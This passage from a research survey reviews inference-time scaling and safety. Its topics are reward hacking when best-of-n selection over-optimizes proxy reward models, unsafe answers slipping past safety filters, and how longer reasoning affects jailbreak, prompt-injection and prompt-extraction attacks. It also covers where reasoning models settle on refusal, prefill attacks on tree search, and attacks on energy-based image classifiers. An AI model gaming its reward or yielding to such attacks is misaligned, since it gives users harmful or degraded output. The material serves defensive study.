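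Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would slow the rise in gold reward but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues think gold reward falls mainly because selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Selection would then favor answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

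*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with newer models to study how much preference data a given amount of selection requires. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The highest gold reward from best-of-n grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M accounted for 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but they rule out growth in proportion to √M, which accounted for 80.3%.

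Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No way of selecting answers can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about ten times as many draws. With more selection than this, the limit stops rising, and a real proxy may start to mislead.

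Experiments with a gold model can establish the shape of the curve, because the gold model rates every answer and does so consistently, but not what people would think of the answers at the peak. The gold model is a trained network that makes errors, and an answer that both models overrate counts as a success. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. Aouad and colleagues found that the trend remained after they added random noise that changed about a third of their labels, but human mistakes are often systematic, as when raters prefer an answer that only looks correct.

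The decline also appears when the true reward comes from known correct answers rather than another network's ratings. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general reward model called OASST to pick among the samples. For several generators, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's ratings kept rising.

### Finding the best n

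If true reward peaks at some n, a developer could try to find the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a setting, such as n in best-of-n, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs when the true reward is lower beyond some value of the setting than at that value, even though the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call the last such value the hacking threshold.

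To locate the threshold, they replace each proxy rating with its percentile u among the generator's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u. Best-of-n returns a response at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Treating n as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives

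∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

A best n above 1 exists only if more draws help at first and hurt later. Drawing two answers instead of one helps exactly when r(u) is positively correlated with u. More draws eventually hurt if r(u) is falling as u approaches 1, because a large n returns answers from the very top percentiles. For more draws to help at first, Khalaf and colleagues instead require r(u) to rise at the very bottom of the scale. That condition can give the wrong answer, because a single draw is equally likely to come from any percentile and the bottom has no special influence.

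In one of their examples, the true reward r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best answers, at the 92nd percentile, have a reward of 1. The average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw (n = 1), peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. A developer who tried only n = 1 and n = 80 would see an improvement but miss most of the available gain.

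Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using responses that have both a proxy rating and a true one. It can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's proxy reward. A λ near zero makes all n responses almost equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses, with an average of μ + 1. Because it comes close to the optimum of preference tuning, a developer can use it to try different strengths of tuning without training a new model for each. However, reward hacking still lowers the true reward if μ is too high.

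HedgeTune needs true ratings for its sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The threshold is only as good as those ratings. It is also an average over prompts, whereas the analysis by Huang and colleagues implies that the best n differs between prompts.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they used a Pythia language model to generate 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's ratings as the true reward and built a proxy that matched them except among the top-rated summaries, where it reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 upward. Because the researchers built the reversal into the proxy,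 the experiment confirms that tuning can avoid a known fault but does not measure how common such faults are.

In the second test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. In half of the setups, they added 25% noise to the labels. The proxies then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell as n grew, all three methods reached its peak once tuned. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. Tuning therefore protects a developer from choosing too large an n, but it cannot make a bad reward model useful.

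### Selection after a safety filter

The experiments described so far measured how well a system followed instructions, summarized a post or solved a problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured how often best-of-n returns a harmful answer. Their system draws n answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward, or no answer if none remain. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer is unsafe even though the safety model accepted it.

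Two errors have to combine for this to happen. The filter must accept an unsafe answer, and the reward model must rank that answer above every safe one that passed. For any reward level t, let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The system returns an unsafe answer with probability at least

(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ,

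which is the chance that at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above t and no accepted safe answer does. If the accepted unsafe answers outscore every possible safe one, setting t at the highest safe score turns this into 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, the formula for a harmful output that ordinary best-of-n ranks first. A filter that accepts a tenth as many of these answers only delays the problem until n is about ten times as large.

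In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of draws were safe and accepted by a filter, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the other 60% were correctly rejected. The unsafe answers had a lower true reward, but the errors in the reward model's ratings were five times as large for them, so a few got very high scores. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192. When the rating errors were equally large for safe and unsafe answers, drawing more samples instead reduced the unsafe share, which reached zero by n = 32.

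For the test on a language model, the researchers drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark determined which were actually unsafe. The researchers then repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The table gives the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe. Its last two columns split the n = 256 figure into cases where no safe answer passed the filter and cases where an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones.

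| Filter | Reward model | n = 1 | n = 256 | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

Both Llama Guard rows use the same answers and the same filter decisions, so the whole difference between them comes from how the two reward models ranked the answers. The generator's weights never changed, but selecting with one reward model raised the rate of harmful answers by nearly half, and selecting with the other lowered it by a quarter. This is direct evidence that the generator's safety training alone did not determine how often a user would get a harmful answer when inference maximized a learned preference score.

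With Beaver, the proxy reward rose steadily with n, while the answers got worse according to GPT-5 mini, a second judge that Wachi and colleagues told to mark down both unsafe and useless answers. The rise in the unsafe rate with ShieldGemma is less certain, since the standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. All the rates leave out prompts for which no answer passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, such cases fell from 14.2% at n = 1 to 1.3% at n = 256, so the share of all requests that got an unsafe answer probably rose more than the table suggests. No people checked the labels, and an error by the HarmBench classifier would count as an error by the filter. The lower rate with Skywork may not hold beyond 256 draws.

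Wachi and colleagues propose coverage control, which limits how far selection can concentrate on a few accepted answers. Their method first clips the rewards to a fixed range, so that none can be extremely high. It then draws one of the accepted answers at random, using the straight-line weighting that Huang and colleagues proposed. A parameter β sets the strength of the control.

If a share κ of the accepted answers is unsafe and the clipped range has width S, the method returns an unsafe answer with probability at most

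κ + √(κ(1 − κ)S/β),

however large n is. In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, S was 4 and β was 1, which gives a limit of 34%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, so the guarantee was very loose but the method worked well. It worked less well with weaker control: at β = 0.02, the rate reached 15.2% at n = 8,192. The method also cannot identify which accepted answers are unsafe, so it cannot fix a poor filter. And with Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and limiting its influence gave up part of that benefit.

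### What the remedies cost

A cap on n is the simplest remedy and the only one here that saves computation. Its main drawback is that finding the right cap requires either true ratings, as HedgeTune does, or a prediction from the reward model's size and training data. A cap also misses good answers on prompts where the generator rarely produces them. It can also make a system less safe. With Skywork, stopping at n = 1 would have left the unsafe rate at 9.1% instead of 6.8%.

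Regularization keeps the output distribution close to the original model's. Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson do this at inference time, and a KL penalty does it during training. With soft best-of-n, the system must still generate and score all n answers, and it often returns one that is not the highest rated. If the reward model is accurate, this lowers quality without any benefit. The developer also has to choose how strongly to regularize, and choosing safely requires the same true ratings that a cap would need.

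Pessimistic selection assumes that a very high rating may be a mistake. The straight-line weighting by Huang and colleagues, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, is also a form of regularization, but it penalizes the χ² divergence, which is the squared relative change in a response's probability, averaged over the original model's responses. The χ² divergence grows much more than KL divergence when one rare answer becomes common. Raising an answer's probability from 0.01% to 10%, and scaling down the rest evenly, produces a KL divergence of 0.6 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy did not fall as n grew, and beyond a certain n the proxy reward stopped rising. The method gains less when the high ratings are correct, as happened with Skywork. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n, while *Best-of-Tails* aims for a middle course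 between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

An ensemble combines the ratings of several reward models, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. An answer that only one model overrates then loses its advantage. Developers have to train every model and run each one on all n answers, so five models take about five times as much computation as one. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Khalaf and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes, and an answer that all of them overrate will still be picked.

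## Experiments on longer reasoning and tree search

Best-of-n uses extra computation to generate more answers. A system can also use it on a single answer, by reasoning for longer before it responds, revising the text until the model gives it a high probability, or searching through partial answers. Longer reasoning is still autoregressive sampling and doesn't maximize any score. Revision and search both favor outputs with a high learned score, which is the model's own probability for revision and usually a separate reward for search.

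### Longer reasoning under attack

A reasoning model writes a long passage of intermediate text before responding to the user. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They varied how much the models reasoned, but did not train them against the attacks or warn them beforehand.

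Extra reasoning helped most on tasks where success and failure were unambiguous. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked span of hostile text. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. Attack success usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. In a few tests it rose first, which the researchers attribute to the model needing some reasoning before it could follow the attacker's instructions.

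Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusal) with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and looked at the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Those responses became safer almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But an automated attacker that adapted to the model's answers succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

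Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to ambiguous requests. Many of the requests were for information with both harmful and harmless uses, and the attacker could remove the harmful intent from the wording. The grader still compared the answer with the original request, so it could count an answer as harmful even though OpenAI's policies allowed it. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means the test cannot distinguish a weak refusal from a disagreement about what to refuse.

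A smaller test with people avoids part of the problem because expert judges decided whether an answer broke OpenAI's policies. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but the top three levels were within two percentage points of each other, too small a difference to be meaningful with 80 prompts per level. More reasoning made these models harder to break but, unlike on the arithmetic tasks, did not bring attack success near zero.

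The researchers think extra reasoning helps only with applying a rule to an unfamiliar prompt. The model must also be able to tell instructions apart from other text, a rule must cover the case, and the model must know that rule. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One prompt designed to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could watch for such attacks by checking for unusually short reasoning.

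*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. It measured resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in a document), prompt extraction (attempts to reveal a secret in the model's instructions) and plain harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories. It then scored the reasoning by itself, as if the attacker could read it. The table gives examples of how resistance changed between the shortest and longest reasoning.

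| Test | Final answer | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to under 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed around 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

Despite its title, the paper reaches the same conclusion as OpenAI's paper about final answers. More reasoning helped against injection and extraction, where the prompt contained an explicit rule to follow, but made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests. The two papers differ in whether they assume the reasoning stays hidden.

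Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If every token of reasoning has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p = 0.01%, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This assumes that p stays at that level throughout, but once a model's reasoning has reached a refusal, the chance of a harmful token may be almost zero.

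The practical risk also differs between the three tests. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, and harmful instructions there are as useful to an attacker as in the answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that planted instructions matter less if the model follows them only in its reasoning and then gives the right answer. Hiding the reasoning does not remove every risk, because a model may act before it answers. When the researchers let Phi-4-reasoning call simulated tools during its reasoning, its resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% with 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000.

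McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra computation helps mainly when training has already given a model some resistance to the kind of input it faces. They tested this on models that read both images and text, using images altered to make the model write a particular sentence. An instruction to disregard text in the image made the sentence much less likely in a model with extensive training on altered images. The same instruction had little effect on a model with some of this training and made the attack easier on a model with none. The experiments did not measure refusal of harmful requests, but if refusal works the same way, longer reasoning would strengthen it in a model that recognizes a disguised request as harmful and do little for one that does not.

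The OpenAI models date from 2024 and the open ones are small by current standards, so the direction of these results is more likely to apply to newer models than the exact rates are.

### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A chat model without reasoning has to start refusing or complying from its first tokens, which is why its safety training can be shallow. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point where refusal or compliance is determined in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five passages of reasoning and then five responses from each passage. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

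Fixing the reasoning passage substantially reduced the variation in responses to the same prompt in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, fixing the passage would not have reduced the variation. The response therefore depends almost entirely on the reasoning, at least on prompts where the model does not refuse every time.

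The researchers then selected prompts for which different reasoning led to opposite outcomes. They cut off each reasoning passage after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In another model trained to imitate the same larger model, the same openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed gradually over the whole passage.

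This suggests that reasoning can move shallow alignment earlier in the output without removing it. If a model's first sentence of reasoning decides whether it complies, the thousands of tokens that follow add little protection. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety policies, while the imitating models had no documented safety training. That may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and architecture. This part of the study used 32 selected prompts for each model, so the result does not show how often the first sentence decides the outcome in general.

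Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from a model's internal state at one token whether the model would refuse. In several models with weak safety, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed ones that close the reasoning before the response begins. Models with stronger safety showed little or no drop.

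Yin and colleagues interpret this as the model intending to refuse, then suppressing that intention at the end. The probe does not fully support that reading. Its examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to recognize harmful subject matter instead. Other researchers, cited by Yamaguchi and colleagues, have found that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model might recognize a request as harmful throughout its reasoning without ever intending to refuse.

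An intervention gives better evidence that something near the end of the reasoning suppresses refusal. Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the probe's prediction at the closing tokens. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered it most brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals in two distilled DeepSeek models. Longer reasoning may therefore weaken refusal in some models, even though Wu and colleagues found refusal roughly stable overall.

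Both studies examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and their findings are compatible. The first sentence can determine what the model eventually does, while a probe still detects harm until just before the response begins.

Yin and colleagues used the drop to choose training examples for a repair. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 for which the probe's prediction fell furthest from its earlier level, then fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on only those. The table compares the result with training on the whole set. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and all figures are percentages.

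| Model and measure | Before repair | 700 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, attack success on JailbreakBench | 32.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| R1-7B, attack success on JailbreakBench | 31.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| R1-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak | 19.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| R1-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak | 38.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| R1-8B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 42.7 | 41.7 | 40.7 |
| R1-7B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 45.4 | 44.7 | 42.9 |

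The repair shows that these models need little extra training to refuse much more often. It is less clear whether the choice of examples mattered, because the researchers compared their selection with larger sets chosen by keyword rules or by a language model, but not with 700 random examples. Their main results also do not include an over-refusal rate, so part of the improvement could come from refusing too much.

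### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Power sampling makes a model favor responses that it already considers likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample complete responses at a temperature of 1/α, which raises each response's probability to the power α:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z_α(x),

where Z_α(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Karan and Du wanted to know whether this could match the gains in reasoning that developers get from reinforcement learning.

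Ordinary low-temperature sampling works on one token at a time, unlike power sampling, and this difference can decide whether a model refuses. In the earlier example, 10,000 equally likely refusals begin with "I", and one harmful string, ten times as likely as any single refusal, begins with "Sure". With α = 4, exact power sampling returns the harmful string half the time. Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to the probabilities of the two first tokens, so it picks "Sure" about once in a trillion responses.

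The advantage reverses if the probability is concentrated on refusals instead. Suppose a model gives half its probability to one stock refusal and spreads the other half evenly over 10,000 harmful answers that share a first token. With low-temperature sampling, the model still complies half the time, because the two possible first tokens are equally likely. With power sampling at α = 4, it complies about once in a trillion responses. The effect of power sampling on safety therefore depends on how the model distributes probability among individual refusals and harmful answers, which an ordinary refusal rate does not measure.

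Nobody can compute Z_α(x) for a real model, so Karan and Du use a method called Metropolis–Hastings. The program starts with some text y, picks a random position and lets the model rewrite everything from there on, giving a new text y′. It accepts the change with probability

min{1, [p(y′ | x)^α · q(y | y′)] / [p(y | x)^α · q(y′ | y)]},

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The unknown Z_α(x) cancels out of this ratio. After enough repetitions, the text is a sample from p_α. To speed this up, the program builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten proposals at each stage.

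With so few proposals, the program's behavior can be far from the theoretical distribution, p_α. Karan and Du usually drew proposals from the model at a low temperature, 1/α. In the example with one harmful string, such a proposal would begin with "Sure" about once in a trillion tries, so the program would nearly always return a refusal. A sampler that matched p_α more accurately could be less safe, because p_α gives the harmful string a probability of one half.

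Power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low temperature alone gave 69.0%, and reinforcement learning gave 78.5%. Accuracy changed little for exponents α of 2 or more. But in the example, raising α from 2 to 8 would increase the chance of the harmful string from 1% to 99.99%, so a developer who chose α by accuracy alone could get a very different level of safety. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of exponents as high as 16 on the same benchmark.

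Karan and Du's main experiments covered mathematics, code, science questions and general helpfulness, but not refusal. Two of their three models were base models without a chat model's safety training. Their results therefore don't show whether a model trained to refuse still does so under their method.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports that p_α differs from the original distribution mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model is uncertain. The paper's faster sampler makes most of its proposals there. A safety-trained model is usually very certain about the first words of a refusal, so this sampler might seldom resample them. If the model is uncertain whether to refuse, the sampler would make more proposals at that point. Both predictions would be easy to test.

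Li and colleagues sample from the optimum of preference tuning instead of from p_α. Their method, energy-guided test-time scaling, requires a reward for completed answers. In their experiments, a completion received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer among several completions, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 60.6% to 69.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.7% to 51.0% for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the masked diffusion model. The method took about 7 times as long as ordinary decoding on Qwen3-8B and 31 times as long on LLaDA. Power sampling took about 42 times as long on Qwen3-8B, partly because its proposals have to run one after another.

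These tests also covered only mathematics, code and science. The theory guarantees that the output approaches the distribution defined by the chosen reward, but agreement with a majority does not measure safety. If the vote were between refusing and complying, it would usually make the model's more common response even more common. For example, a model that complied in 60% of attempts at a request would then comply more often.

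A faster version uses a smaller model to write the trial completions and corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities. The correction works poorly when the smaller model almost never writes something that the larger one often does. If the smaller model refused far more often than the larger one, a few trial completions could miss the harmful continuations entirely.

### Tree search guided by partial answers

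Beam search, the simplest form of tree search, keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring partial answers at each step. Monte Carlo tree search also explores possible continuations to select which branch to extend. Both need a reward model that can rate incomplete text.

The right rating for a partial answer depends on how it will end. Suppose a reward model rates a polite opening 90% safe, but 40% of its continuations turn harmful. The model rates a blunter opening 60% safe, though only 5% of its continuations turn harmful. A beam search that keeps one branch would discard the blunter opening before completing it, so a reward model that rated complete answers correctly would not prevent the mistake. Li and colleagues instead complete each candidate several times and average the results, but this takes much more computation.

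Search also applies the reward model's errors repeatedly. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the generator alone. If a program draws four candidates for every token and keeps the one with the highest reward, it can make each token up to four times as likely, and a ten-token passage up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A passage that the generator would almost never produce can then become common if the reward model overrates each of its tokens.

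*Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used search to make a model safer. It tested Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained chat model, under prefill attacks of ten tokens. Without a defense, the model gave harmful answers to 89.7% of the prompts from a version of HEx-PHI. Several search methods, each given the same amount of compute, then chose the continuation using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B as the reward model. Attack success is in percent, and the second benchmark contains 200 dangerous or offensive prompts.

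| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.7 | 66.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4 | 43.5 |
| Beam search | 75.8 | 41.5 |
| Best-of-n | 58.2 | 28.5 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9 | 17.5 |

Every method made the model safer without changing its weights. Standard tree search did worse than best-of-n because it calls the reward model at every step, while best-of-n calls it once per complete answer. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of continuations explored in beam search from two to four, the attack success rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. The main obstacle in this test was therefore the amount of computation rather than a misleading reward.

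SAFFRON-1 reduces that computation with a reward model that rates every possible next token in one pass. The researchers trained it on 4 million Llama Guard ratings of partial texts. The program keeps a set number of partial answers, considers only next tokens to which the language model assigns a reasonably high probability, and continues with the highest-rated ones. Attack success on HEx-PHI was 33.6% when the program kept 64 partial answers and 82.7% when it kept one. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce attack success to around 40%, while the best existing method needed about 190 trillion.

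The new reward model also had a fault that a search could exploit. Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appeared in its training data. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never updates one of the parameters used to rate each such token, so the rating may be arbitrary. A search could then choose a token because of a high rating unrelated to safety. SAFFRON-1 avoids this by giving all unseen tokens a rating of minus infinity. That removes the most obvious errors, but familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order can still get a wrong rating.

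The evidence for SAFFRON-1 is narrower than its attack success rates suggest. The model wrote at most 32 tokens after the prefill, so an answer that turned harmful later would have counted as safe. The main results also don't cover harmless requests, which the model might needlessly refuse because the search favors high safety ratings. Even the widest search failed on a third of the HEx-PHI prompts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the protection by decoding without the search.

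## Experiments on searching directly against a learned score

Best-of-n and tree search can only return text that the generator proposed. A program can also start from one output and change it directly, using the gradient of the learned score to find the change that raises the score fastest. This search can reach outputs that the generator would almost never produce. The network that computes the score was trained on few or no such outputs, so its ratings of them may be arbitrary.

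Gradient search also finds errors far more efficiently than random sampling does. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colors has 3,072 color values. Suppose that nudging any one value up or down by a small fixed amount raises or lowers the error in the score by 0.01. If a program nudges every value at random, most of these changes cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.55. The gradient shows which direction raises the score for each value, so a single step can combine all the changes for a total of 30.7. Random nudges would all go in the right direction with a probability of about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

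### From descent to sampling

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, generated images by starting from noise and repeating the step

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (λ/2) ∇E(xₖ) + √λ · z,

where λ sets the step size and z is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Without the last term, this is gradient descent, which heads for a nearby low point and stays there. With it, the procedure is known as Langevin dynamics. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, its outputs approach samples from the distribution exp(−E)/Z.

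For a one-dimensional example, let E(x) = x²/2, whose distribution is the standard normal. With λ = 0.1, a step from x = 2 goes to 1.9 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the program leaves out the noise, x shrinks by 5% per step and approaches 0. With the noise, x keeps moving and its variance settles at 1.03, close to the correct value of 1.

In practice, researchers often add much less noise than the theory requires. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used a step size of λ = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, when the formula calls for 1.41. If their steps were small enough for the theory to apply, this would be sampling at a temperature of 1/20,000, which is almost plain gradient descent. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler. A procedure described as sampling may therefore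 behave like a search for the lowest energy.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example can arise in two ways. An attacker may alter an input so that the network makes an error, usually keeping the change too small for a person to notice. Or the system's own optimizer may accidentally find an error while searching for a good output. In the second case, nothing keeps the output close to real data, and the search continues as long as the score improves. Following a learned energy function can correct the first kind of error by moving an altered input back toward data similar to the training data, but it can also cause the second kind.

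Most of the early evidence concerns attacks on inputs. Du and Mordatch trained energy networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training lowered the energy of real images and raised the energy of images that the model's own sampler had produced. To classify a photograph, the model calculated its energy under each class and chose the class with the lowest. This was right only 49.6% of the time, but the model resisted attacks unusually well. It did better than a classifier trained on attacked images when the attacker could change each color value by more than 13 on a scale from 0 to 255.

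Grathwohl and colleagues wanted the same robustness in an accurate classifier. A classifier outputs one number f(x, y) for each class y, and normally only the differences between these numbers matter. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The researchers used this unused freedom to define an energy for the image itself:

E(x) = −log Σ exp f(x, y),

where the sum runs over the classes. They then trained the network both to classify images and to give real ones low energy. It classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier.

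Grathwohl and colleagues also used a stronger attack that calculated gradients through the sampling steps the defense applies before classification. Their classifier resisted this attack better than an ordinary one, and ten sampling steps protected it more than one or none. But it did worse than classifiers trained on attacked images for many sizes of change. Under the same attack, Du and Mordatch's model overtook a classifier trained on attacked images only when the permitted change exceeded 18, so the original claim held up for large changes but not for moderate ones. All these attacks were slow, so the researchers tested only 300 images.

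Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, tested whether sampling could protect an existing classifier that had no special training. Their method, called adversarial purification, applies many noisy updates to an image under a separate energy model, then passes the result to the classifier. Enough updates erase the attacker's small changes, but far too many would also erase what the picture showed.

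The researchers first attacked the classifier ignoring the purification, changing each color value by up to 8. They tested the two earlier models the same way. Each cell shows the accuracy in percent on normal images, then on attacked ones.

| Energy model | No updates | 10 updates | 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 78.9 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.8 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 12.6 | 75.5 / 23.8 |
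| Du and Mordatch | 47.1 / 32.2 | 48.9 / 36.7 | 48.7 / 37.5 |

Ten updates, the number used in the earlier papers, made little difference for any of the models. Only the new model benefited greatly from a long run of updates. Any robustness the earlier models had came mainly from how their networks were trained, not from sampling at inference time.

An attack designed for the purification reduced the new system's accuracy on attacked images from 78.9% to 54.9%. The attack averaged gradients over 15 random runs and, to keep the calculation manageable, treated purification as if it left the image unchanged. For comparison, Hill and colleagues report accuracies of 45.8% for a standard classifier trained on attacked images and 62.5% for the best such classifier.

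An energy model trained throughout with Adam, a common optimizer, produced realistic images after about 100 search updates but oversaturated ones after a long run. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent for the later part of training fixed this. A learned energy can therefore look sound at the search length its developers tested and fail at a longer one.

Other work on testing defenses gives reasons to treat the 54.9% as an upper limit. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the standard test AutoAttack, combines four attacks because some of them fail badly on particular classifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that randomness and repeated calls to a network obscure the gradients an attacker needs, so a failed attack may reflect a poor gradient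 estimate rather than a strong defense. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined a later purifier based on an energy model. The strongest attack reported by that purifier's developers also treated purification as leaving the image unchanged, so the same doubt applies to their result.

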